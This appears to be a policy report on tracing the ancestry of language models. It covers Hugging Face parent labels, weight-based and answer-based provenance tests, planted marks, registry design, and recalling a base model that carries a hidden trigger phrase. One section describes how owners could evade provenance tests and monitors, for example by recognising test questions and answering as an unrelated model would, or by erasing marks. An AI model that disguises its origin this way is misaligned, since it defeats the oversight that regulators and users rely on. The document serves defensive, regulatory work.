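A rule requiring uploaders to name a parent model would help only if they answered honestly or somebody could check. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the parent, so its records show how often people do this when no law requires it. When the label is missing or false, researchers have developed tests that look for signs of the parent in a model's weights or answers.

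### What uploaders declare

Anyone uploading a model to Hugging Face can tag it with its parent's name and state whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the roughly 1.5 million models then on the site named a parent. Some of the others have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but the figure doesn't show how many.

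Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and could compare licences for about 320,000 parent-child pairs, which fits that low figure. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million recorded links among about 1.86 million models, or 1.6 per model, which is too high to fit it. Merges have several parents, but Laufer and colleagues found them much rarer than other derivatives, so they probably can't explain the difference. The newer dataset may record some links more than once.

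Where uploaders do name a parent, large families of models can be traced. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives across five generations, and some family trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. However, only 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified two or more times, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Recording just the immediate parent would therefore connect most downloaded derivatives to their base.

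Longer chains are harder to trace by their labels because one missing label disconnects every model below it from the base model. If each uploader had an 80% chance of naming the parent, a chain of five links would be complete only about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33).

Uploaders also get other fields wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of pairs, usually because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, that licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms. Uploaders who overlook a duty in the parent's licence may be just as careless about a duty to a registry.

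In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 software developers who use such models (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most, so the true shares could be lower.

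| Obstacle to tracing ancestry | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across several websites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping modifications | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derivatives not clearly linked to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Most of the missing base model labels seem to result from neglect. In a survey, about 64% of publishers said time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while only 10% said the same of secrecy about the base model. The 10% figure may be too low, because people with something to hide are less likely to answer a survey or to admit it, but a short compulsory field would probably still fix many of the missing labels. Training software could fill it in. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivatives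 already have a description containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Few people check whether a base model label is accurate. To verify a base model, 60% of publishers and 40% of users rely on the website's tags and descriptions, while 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspect the weights or audit the model manually.

### Comparing weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Training changes them a great deal, but some effects of the starting values remain, even after fine-tuning.

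Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for these effects in the order of a model's hidden units. A layer has thousands of units, each with its own weights, and their order is arbitrary. If somebody swaps two units along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Two developers who train separately have no reason to end up with similar units in the same positions, whereas somebody who fine-tunes a model leaves each unit where it was. The test has four steps:

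1. Take the same layer from both models, and pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other.
2. Check whether the paired units are in the same positions, so that unit 1 goes with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing at least this much agreement if the models had started from separate random weights.
4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the results.

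The chance that five units would all line up by luck is one in 120. With ten units it is one in 3.6 million, and with thousands it is effectively zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs. In the comparisons with Llama 2, p-values were below about 10^-307 for related models and between 0.16 and 0.88 for unrelated ones. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's original training data. The European Commission would expect a modified model to count as new at one third, so a derivative can legally count as new and still be easy to trace.

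The test also distinguishes shared ancestry from similar training. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and data order, and the test correctly identified them as unrelated. For the same reason, it won't detect distillation into a model with its own starting weights.

A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 would match both each other and Llama 2, so an inspector might learn which family the assistant belongs to but not which model it was built from. Other methods try to reconstruct the tree of which model was derived from which. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports reconstructing a tree of more than 500 models from their weights.

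Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test for a direct parent. They reason that what a child model kept from its parent, plus what it lost or changed in fine-tuning, should add up to what the parent knew. To estimate the lost part, they construct a third model with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_P and θ_C are the parent's and child's weights, and θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. They then put the same questions to all three models. For language models they used 300 questions and collected five answers to each. A small neural network, trained on pairs whose relationship is already known, combines the child's answers with the third model's and scores how closely the result matches the parent's. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of descent.

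In families of small image classifiers, true parents typically scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents about 0.55, great-grandparents about 0.42, and unrelated models below 0.2. These differences could help a registry catch someone who built on a model the authorities had suspended but declared the derivative's harmless grandparent as its base.

For language models, Shang and colleagues correctly identified 97% of descendants in the Llama 3.1 family and 99% in the Qwen 2.5 family, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs, respectively. Across four other families, they identified 98% to 99% of descendants and wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of unrelated pairs. The exact error rates are uncertain because the samples were small, with 27 Llama derivatives, 51 Qwen derivatives and 20 derivatives from the other four families combined.

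The method also needs the parent's starting weights, which companies seldom publish. Shang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the published Llama 3.1 as the starting point and testing whether later fine-tunes descended from earlier ones. To use the method on a base model, a registry would have to get that model's starting weights from the developer.

### Comparing answers

An inspector often can't get the weights. The bank's customer-service assistant may run on the start-up's servers, where outsiders can only ask it questions.

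In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use the fact that a fine-tuned model often picks the same next word as its parent. They give both models random prompts and count how often their next words match. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish the same way.

Unrelated models also agree quite often, so a raw count of agreements is weak evidence that one model came from another. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compare the suspect with several control models, which are similar in purpose to the supposed parent but unrelated to the suspect. They conclude that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

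Suppose an inspector tries 1,000 prompts on the bank's assistant. The assistant gives the same next word as the registered base on 520 of them, and as the closest control on 410. That gap is far larger than chance would normally produce with that many prompts, so the assistant is probably a derivative of the base. If the closest control had agreed on 510, the inspector could conclude very little.

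On two collections with over 600 models in total, the method found 80% to 90% of true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were correct. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so commercial models may behave differently. If none of the controls resembles the supposed parent, even an unrelated suspect may seem unusually close to it. Extensive fine-tuning can also hide a real relationship.

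Zhu and colleagues found that similar outputs can be misleading. CodeLlama, a programming model built from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 in its next-word probabilities than the original Llama and Amber were, though neither of those shares Llama 2's starting weights. An inspector therefore shouldn't accept a simple similarity score. The finding doesn't refute Nikolić and colleagues' method, which identifies the candidate a suspect most resembles rather than measuring how close it is to one base.

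*Stemma* (2026) proposes a test that needs only ordinary written answers from the suspected derivative. It also uses the original model's scores for every possible next word, which the registered developer could provide.

### Planting a mark

A developer can also plant a hidden mark in a model's weights before release and look for it later in suspected derivatives. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that lets successive developers in a chain each add their own mark. Each developer can then check for their mark with a secret key, without the original model or anyone else's key.

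The key selects groups of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign. Adding up a group's weights with those signs produces one bit of the mark, which is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it isn't. For example, suppose a group has four weights, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and the key gives them the signs +, −, + and −:

0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3

This group currently represents 0. To store a 1, the developer has to raise the total above zero, and adds a safety margin so that later training doesn't easily reverse it. Zhang and colleagues use a margin of 0.5, so the total must rise by 0.8. Moving each weight by 0.2 in the right direction gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0:

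0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.5

Real groups are much larger, so each weight changes far less. The method stores each of the mark's 32 bits in many parts of the model. Whoever checks the mark combines the copies of each bit, counting those furthest from zero most.

Zhang and colleagues put four marks into each of three small language models, with a round of full fine-tuning between marks. Every bit of every mark survived. The marks also survived LoRA and four other lightweight fine-tuning methods, and the models' scores on general tests hardly changed. Two older marking methods lost many bits in the same experiment.

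The checker accepts a claim if at least 24 of the 32 bits are right. It accepted one of 200 wrong keys, which is roughly what we'd expect if wrong keys give random bits, since random bits should pass about 0.35% of the time. One of the older methods accepted 176 of the 200 wrong keys, so a registry would need to test any marking scheme independently before relying on it.

These experiments used three models from the same family, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models. A mark also can't help trace derivatives of models that developers released without one.

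### After fine-tuning, compression and merging

The published error rates come from different models and different kinds of test, so they don't provide a ranking.

| Test | What the tester needs | After fine-tuning | After compression or pruning (removing weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs | An adapted version traced the smaller Llama 3.2 models to layers of Llama 3.1 |
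| Shang and colleagues | Both models' weights and the parent's starting weights | Found 97–99% of descendants, flagged 1–3% of unrelated pairs | Much less reliable for heavily pruned language models |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and the controls | Found 80–90% of derivatives; 5–10% of flags were wrong | Extensive changes can hide the relationship |
| Zhang and colleagues | The suspect's weights and the secret key | All bits survived three rounds | At least 29 of 32 bits after 4-bit rounding; 27 in the worst-affected mark after removing 60% of weights at random |

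There is less evidence about merges. Shang and colleagues included some merged models in their Qwen family but reported only one error rate for the whole family. Zhang and colleagues didn't test merging.

Judging by the mark's arithmetic, a merge of two fine-tuned models should keep a mark that their shared base had before fine-tuning. Averaging the two models' weights also averages each group's total, and both models should have inherited the mark. A mark in only one of them is less likely to survive. A total of 0.5 in the marked model and −0.3 in the other averages to 0.1, which still represents 1. But 0.5 and −0.7 average to −0.1, which changes the bit to 0. Marks would therefore be better at showing which base a merge came from than which fine-tunes went into it.

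### Screening millions of models

A regulator might want to search a whole website for derivatives of a suspended model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts over two million models. Suppose it hosts exactly 2 million, 1,000 of them descend from the suspended model, and a test catches 99% of descendants but also flags 1% of unrelated models.

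| | Number of models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True descendants | 1,000 | 990 |
| Unrelated models | 1,999,000 | 19,990 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 20,980 |

Of the 20,980 flagged models, 990 (4.7%) are real descendants. If Hugging Face deleted every flagged model, it would remove about 20 wrongly flagged models for each real descendant.

The same test is much more useful on a model already under suspicion. A positive result multiplies the odds that a model is a descendant by 99, because descendants are 99 times as likely to be flagged as other models. For a model picked at random, the odds start at 1 to 1,999 and remain low even after a positive result. But if a former employee says that the start-up used the suspended base, and an inspector gives this about a 50% chance of being true, a positive test raises the probability to 99%.

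The share of correct flags also depends on how many descendants the base has. If the suspended base had 100,000 descendants on the site, the test would flag 99,000 of them and 19,000 unrelated models, so 84% of the flags would be right. The 90% to 95% reported by Nikolić and colleagues likewise depends on how common true derivatives were in their collections, and would be much lower in a search for rare ones.

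A second test could reduce the false matches. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both tests would flag about 980 true descendants and 200 unrelated models, so 83% of those flags would be right. But the mistakes may not be independent, because an unrelated model that resembles a descendant on one test may also resemble one on the other.

A test that allows a stricter threshold is better. With Zhu and colleagues' method, a regulator could ignore any p-value above one in a billion. Two million comparisons would then produce an average of 0.002 false matches, and the p-values for related models in the Llama 2 comparisons would still be well below the threshold. But the method is this precise only for models with the same design as the base, and the regulator would have to download the weights of every candidate.

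A planted mark also allows a strict threshold. If a wrong key gives random bits, at least 29 of the mark's 32 bits would match by chance about once in 780,000 tries, or two or three times in 2 million models. Models with weights rounded to 4 bits would still pass this threshold. A registry that checked every model for thousands of different marks would need longer marks. That seems feasible, since Zhang and colleagues recovered a 512-bit mark without error.

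Mass screening is plausible for open models that nobody has tried to disguise. With a weaker test, screening is useful only for choosing which models to examine more closely. A flag might justify a letter asking the uploader to name the parent model, but not a fine.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely certain weights varied in each layer of the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied developing Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had used some open-source code and followed the licences.

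A correlation of 0.927 isn't the probability that the models are related. Separately trained models might also show similar patterns, for instance if weights tend to vary more in later layers. We'd need the same measurement for many pairs of models known to be unrelated to interpret the figure. If those pairs rarely scored above 0.5, 0.927 would be strong evidence that the models are related, but if they often scored 0.9, it would be weak evidence.

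The two models also have different designs. Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", which has many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each word, while Qwen 2.5 14B uses all its weights for every word. Zhu and colleagues' basic test requires identical designs, so it couldn't have settled the matter. Their adapted version can compare parts of different models and would have been more informative than the correlation.

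The evidence was much clearer for Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B, which has the same design, and got a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Two other models of that design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already acknowledged the connection, so the case also served as a check on the test.

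Regulators should expect disputes like the one over Pangu, because a company could lose its reputation or its right to sell a product if its model is found to derive from another. Their findings would be easier to defend if they chose the test, the threshold and the unrelated comparison models before examining the suspect model, and let the accused company repeat the analysis.

### Deliberate concealment

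Changing a model's name or deleting its label doesn't affect any of these tests. It is less clear how well they work against someone who knows about them and wants to avoid detection.

The basic test of hidden units fails if somebody rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues designed an adapted test for this case, which compares how units respond to text. It still recognised a derivative of Llama 2 after they replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained version. The adapted test doesn't give an exact p-value, although its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread out much as real p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues can't rule out that other ways of disguising a derivative would defeat it.

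Tests that use only answers are easier to defeat, because the suspect model's owner controls what the inspector sees. The owner could recognise the test questions and answer them differently, or alter the model's answers in general. Nikolić and colleagues leave this problem for later work, and *Stemma* assumes that no owner tries to evade the test. Shang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness even though it uses weights. Language models became harder to trace when the experimenters trained them to answer the test questions as an unrelated model would. Fresh questions can solve this, so an inspector should keep the questions secret.

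Someone trying to remove a planted mark without the key doesn't know which weights to change, so they have to change many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' harshest fine-tuning test, 25 of the mark's 32 bits survived, one more than the 24 needed for a match. Longer training at that intensity might have erased the mark, though it could also have damaged the model.

Distillation is the most serious gap in tracing. Shang and colleagues tried to trace distilled image classifiers by distilling them back into the original model's design. They traced 76% of the better copies but only 36% of the worst, and even the better copies had lost much of the original's accuracy. They did not report the same experiment for language models.

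Hiding a model's origin is usually expensive or makes the model worse, so the tests could still deter a start-up that wants to avoid the expense of training its own base model. A well-funded company with skilled engineers could probably evade them. In that case, an inspector would do better to look for evidence outside the model, such as training logs, cloud bills or signed records made during training.

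The most reliable tests also require the weights of the suspected derivative, which their owner may refuse to hand over. An inspector would need legal authority to obtain the weights of the bank's assistant, and the European Commission's powers rarely apply to a start-up that only fine-tunes models.

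## What would a lineage record need to support enforcement?

A developer can write down a model's parents in seconds while making it, but an inspector may later need the weights, legal powers and a good test to work them out. To support enforcement, a record needs more than a parent's name, because when someone finds a flaw in a base model, officials have to identify the exact file, find the models made from it, and contact whoever is responsible for each one.

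### A minimum record

Seven fields would cover most derivatives.

| Field | Who would supply it | Who could check it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | The registry or hosting site | Anyone, by looking it up |
| Hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weights | The developer's software | Anyone who has the file, by recalculating it |
| Links to every parent | The developer, or the training software | The host can check that each parent's entry exists, and an inspector with the weights can test the ancestry |
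| Type and size of the change | The developer, or the training software | An inspector, from training logs and cloud bills |
| Responsible party | The developer | The host or registry, from company records or identity documents |
| Test results | The developer or an outside tester | The registry, by repeating a sample of the tests |
| Signature | The developer | Anyone, using the developer's public key |

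A model's name can't serve as its identifier, because uploaders rename models and reuse old names. A web address can't either, because the bank's assistant might stay at one address for years while the start-up replaces the model behind it every few months. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research institute, describes its own record system, which keeps a model's identity separate from the address where people use it.

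The parent field should list every model that went into a merge, the base model that an adapter needs, and any teacher model whose answers the developer deliberately collected for training. It should also state how each parent was used, since officials would treat a fine-tune of a flawed model differently from a model that only learned from its answers.

An empty parent field could mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, or that they don't know where it came from. The record should require them to say which. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners on listing software components, lists explicit marking of unknown information among its major changes. A hobbyist who built on an unlabelled model from a forum could then honestly write "unknown", and a cautious buyer could avoid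 the hobbyist's model for that reason.

Test results should quote the hash of the file that the developer tested, which would expose anyone who tests one version and releases another.

### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a completely different one.

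*Sentry* (2025) describes how developers combine hashes with signatures. For the bank's assistant, the procedure would be:

1. The start-up's software calculates the hash of the weights.
2. It signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the start-up has. It can sign the rest of the record in the same way.
3. The bank receives the file and calculates the hash again.
4. The bank uses the start-up's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature matches.

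If the check succeeds, the bank knows that someone with the start-up's key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. If each record also includes the hashes of its parents' records, nobody can change an older record without detection.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format covers all the files in a model's folder, and Nvidia already uses it to sign the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). But a company that downloads a model still generally has to set up the signature check by hand.

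With Sigstore, a signing service, developers don't have to look after a key. They can log in with an existing GitHub or Google account and get a short-lived certificate. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021, so signing millions of models looks feasible. However, a GitHub account isn't a legal identity, so a regulator that wanted to fine somebody would need the host to know who owns the account.

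### What a valid record can hide

A hash can't show whether one model was derived from another, because the hashes of a model and its fine-tune look as different as those of two unrelated models. If the start-up built its assistant on a suspended model but names a harmless one as the parent, it can still sign the record, and the record will pass every check. The parent's hash identifies only the file the start-up claims to have used.

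It is just as hard to detect a parent that the developer left out. In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) considers one model with two parents and another with three, whose developers both list the same two. The two records are identical, so studying them cannot reveal which is incomplete.

Salas also simulated an organisation that trains models on examples approved under its policies, with records linking each example to the policy clauses it depended on. Six changes to the policies produced 40 cases in which an approved example no longer complied. Following the complete links found all 40.

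Salas then removed one important link from each of six record packages. The search now found only 34 of the 40 cases, so each package kept one example that it should have dropped. All six packages still passed their integrity checks, because every hash matched and no document was missing. When Salas checked every remaining example directly against the new policies, all six packages failed. When Salas removed an unimportant link from each package instead, all six passed both checks.

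This experiment used simulated packages, and its links ran from training examples to policy clauses, not from models to their parents, so it doesn't show how often real developers omit a parent. But the argument about incomplete records applies to any kind of link, so a registry needs some checks that start from the model itself. It could run ancestry tests on a random sample of uploads, or test models directly for a known flaw.

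A lineage record would need more than ordinary tests of a model's answers, which can miss differences in training. Salas compared two real adapters for a Qwen model whose training examples contradicted each other in 32 cases. The two adapters gave identical plans on all 80 test questions that didn't mention the policy.

Another approach is to have the training system write the record, so that the developer can't easily choose what it contains. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several such tools. AIBoMGen signs a record of the data, settings and software during training. Atlas uses protected areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't easily tamper with.

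A system like this could record which weights the start-up loaded, but it couldn't show whether the start-up had secretly made them earlier from a suspended model on another computer. It would also record a million training answers without showing which model wrote them. The tools for this work are still young. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and tracing AI systems, and found that many described designs or prototypes while fewer tested them in realistic working conditions.

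### Existing formats

The software industry already uses bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. If someone finds a security hole in a component, its users can search these lists to see which of their programs contain that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what these documents should contain. It includes each model's identifier, hash and producer, and a signature from the document's author. It puts a model's lineage in a general description, along with its abilities and limitations. A person can read that, but an automated search for every descendant of a flawed base model may miss a parent named only in prose. The list also has a separate field for software that is "largely derived from" other software, which would be a better place for the link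 to the parent model.

The G7 list is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a list of 48 optional fields can't work as a minimum and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They want industry and government to agree on a smaller set first. The two most common file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already store lineage, so the main obstacle is agreeing on what to record.

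The EU comes closer to requiring parent links. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form on which developers list the name and version of any model they modified or fine-tuned to make their own. Authorities can see this list on request, and so can companies that build on the model. Developers also use the form to provide evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash or, for an online service, its web address.

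But on the form, providers list only parent models that were already on the market, and the field doesn't mention teacher models used in distillation. Most fine-tuners won't fill in the form because they don't count as providers under the AI Act. The code also exempts qualifying open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. So the form has the field that the 2024 registry design lacked, but the start-up that made the bank's assistant would probably never fill it in.

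The Shenzhen institute's system records a fuller chain. When the institute adapted DeepSeek's V4 models to problems such as scheduling and delivery planning, it recorded five stages: further training on specialist text, fine-tuning, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and evaluation. At the end of each stage, software records the files and settings used. One copy of the record stays next to the model and another goes into a central registry, so the history survives if either copy is lost.

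Every link also has a label for how well the system knows it:

- "Exact manifest" means that the later stage read the earlier stage's record directly.
- "Path match" means that the later stage loaded its weights from the place where the earlier one had saved them.
- "Missing" means that there isn't enough information to make the link.

A registry could use similar labels to separate parent models that software recorded from those that a person entered. The institute, though, was tracking its own work and had no reason to deceive itself. Even so, its staff can run an evaluation without saying which deployment they are testing, and the system then can't automatically trace the scores to a particular set of weights.

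Public records are much less complete. Erfan and colleagues used a standard tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Basic fields such as the name and version were always present, partly because the tool can fill them in. About 73% of the documents listed a licence and 39% listed any datasets. The section on how the model works, its limits and how its makers tested it was only about 20% complete. The score measures only whether fields are filled in, so a false entry counts as much as a true one.

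### How chemical information gets lost

Chemical suppliers have passed standard records to their customers for decades. Most substances have a CAS number, an identifier from the Chemical Abstracts Service that stays the same whatever a seller calls the product. Water's is 7732-18-5. The last digit is a check on the others, which you multiply by 1, 2, 3 and so on from the right and then add up:

(8 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (7 × 5) + (7 × 6) = 105

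The total ends in 5, so the number is valid. This check catches most typing errors, but like a hash, it can't detect when a supplier gives a valid number for the wrong substance.

Safety data sheets carry the rest of the information in 16 standard sections, including the supplier's name, the hazardous ingredients and how to handle the product. A paint maker who buys ten ingredients reads their sheets and writes a new one for the paint. The new sheet is a summary and can leave out ingredients present only in small amounts. A company that mixes the paint into its own product works from this summary.

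ECHA's import inspections suggest that a good deal of information gets lost between one data sheet and the next, since missing registrations were much more common for substances in mixtures than for substances imported on their own. But the inspectors didn't measure that loss, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

A model's record can avoid this loss by linking to its parents' records instead of summarising them. The links work only while those records exist, so a host that deletes a model should keep the model's record.

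The way data sheets are updated is also worth copying. Under REACH, a supplier who learns of a new hazard must send an updated sheet to everyone who received the product in the previous 12 months. A site like Hugging Face could send a warning to every account that had downloaded a flawed model, although it couldn't reach people who had downloaded it anonymously or got a copy from someone else.

### Recalling a flawed base

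Suppose a researcher finds a hidden trigger phrase in a base model that has five descendants.

| Model | Parents | What its maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Base | Fine-tuned it on chemistry papers |
| Spanish | Base | Fine-tuned it on Spanish text |
| Small Spanish | Spanish | Rounded the weights to fit a laptop |
| Merge | Chemistry and Spanish | Averaged their weights |
| Assistant | Merge | Fine-tuned it for the bank |

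With complete records, a recall could go like this:

1. The registry confirms the flaw, marks the base's entry and publishes its hash. Hosts stop offering the file.
2. The registry searches for models that name the base as a parent, and finds Chemistry and Spanish.
3. It searches for their children and finds Small Spanish and Merge. Merge turns up twice, once through each parent, but needs only one notice.
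4. It searches again and finds Assistant.
5. It sends the trigger phrase and a short test to the responsible party for each model.
6. The developers run the test and report the results, quoting the hash of the file they tested. The registry repeats some of the tests itself.
7. Models that fail stay suspended until their makers fix them. A repaired model gets a new hash and a new entry, so the bank can tell the two versions apart.

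The registry shouldn't suspend all five descendants in step 4, because averaging or further training may have removed the trigger. In Salas's experiment too, following the complete links produced 56 cases to check, and 16 were fine.

Suppose the maker of Spanish forgot to name the base. The search would miss Spanish and Small Spanish but still find Merge and Assistant through Chemistry. If the maker of Merge had also left out Chemistry, the bank would not be notified.

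If developers record each link independently with probability p, a search along a single chain reaches a descendant d steps away with probability p^d. With p = 0.6 and d = 3:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

| Chance that each link is recorded | One step away | Three steps away | Five steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |

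To find 90% of the models three steps away, developers would have to record about 97% of links.

Assistant is three steps from the base, but its chance of having a complete chain back to the base is higher than 22% because two chains lead to Merge. Each is complete with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one is complete is 1 − (0.64 × 0.64), or about 59%. The link from Merge to Assistant must also exist, which lowers the chance to 35%. That figure is slightly too high, because one person fills in both of Merge's parents and might well skip both. If the maker of Merge always lists both or neither, the chance falls to 30%.

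Real omissions won't be independent either. A careless developer may omit the parent for every model they upload, while a company with good software may never miss one. But given the calculation, an easy improvement would be to have every developer name the original base as well as the immediate parent. The registry could then find Assistant from its own entry, even if everyone in between had left their parents out. This works only if the start-up knows the original base, which it would if Merge's description mentioned it.

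### Who should see the record

McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly all of a registry confidential. They worry that details of a model's design would help competitors, and that criminals could use test results to find the best model for a dangerous task. They also expect AI companies to resist a private registry less than a public one. REACH is a precedent, since it publishes how hazardous a chemical is but protects its full composition and manufacturing process.

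These are good reasons to hide test results on dangerous abilities, but weaker ones for hiding a model's parents. If only officials can see the links, a start-up can't find out by itself that its base has a flawed ancestor, and outside researchers can't spot a false or missing parent. For open models, the hash should be public too, since anyone with the file can calculate it and it reveals nothing useful about the weights.

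A company that sells a closed product may not want rivals to know which base it uses. It could tell the registry in confidence, and the registry could show customers only a status such as "no known problem" or "ancestor under recall". The bank would then know to question the start-up without learning what the assistant was built from.

The field recording whether a model's safeguards were removed needs more care, because a public, searchable list of such models would help people who want to misuse them. Hiding the field would protect less than it seems to, since many makers already advertise the removal in their models' names, but a government site needn't make these models easier to find.

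### One registry or many hosts

A government could require a central registry entry for every derivative, or leave the records with hosting sites and demand them when needed.

The main argument for a central registry is that officials could search for all of a flawed base model's descendants in seconds, without asking anyone's permission. But Erfan and colleagues counted 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face, about 1.15 million of them created in 2025, or roughly 3,100 a day. Spending five minutes on each new model's entry would take more than 30 officials working eight hours every day of the year. In practice, officials would store the entries without reading them, and the registry would probably end up with as many poor entries as REACH did.

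Hosts already hold the files, so their software could calculate the hashes during the upload. Access to the records could follow the EU's code of practice. Developers who sign it keep each version of their documentation until 10 years after the model's release. Authorities that request the documentation must state their legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what they strictly need. Keeping the records with developers and restricting requests protects trade secrets better than a central database, which one successful hacker could copy in full.

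If officials rely on hosts, the hosts would need shared identifiers and one format, because a family of models may be spread across several sites. Otherwise, the search would stop wherever a developer had switched sites. A foreign host might also refuse to answer. Written requests are too slow for a dangerous flaw, because officials would have to send a new round for each generation of descendants. Hosts could instead provide an automatic search that takes a model's hash and returns its recorded children.

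The best arrangement is probably to split the records between a central registry and the hosts. The registry would hold full entries for large base models and for the few derivatives whose makers altered the safeguards or trained on dangerous material. Hosts would keep the seven-field record for everything else. Companies that run a derivative on their own servers and never upload it, like the start-up with the bank's assistant, would have to keep the same record and show it to their customers or an inspector on request.
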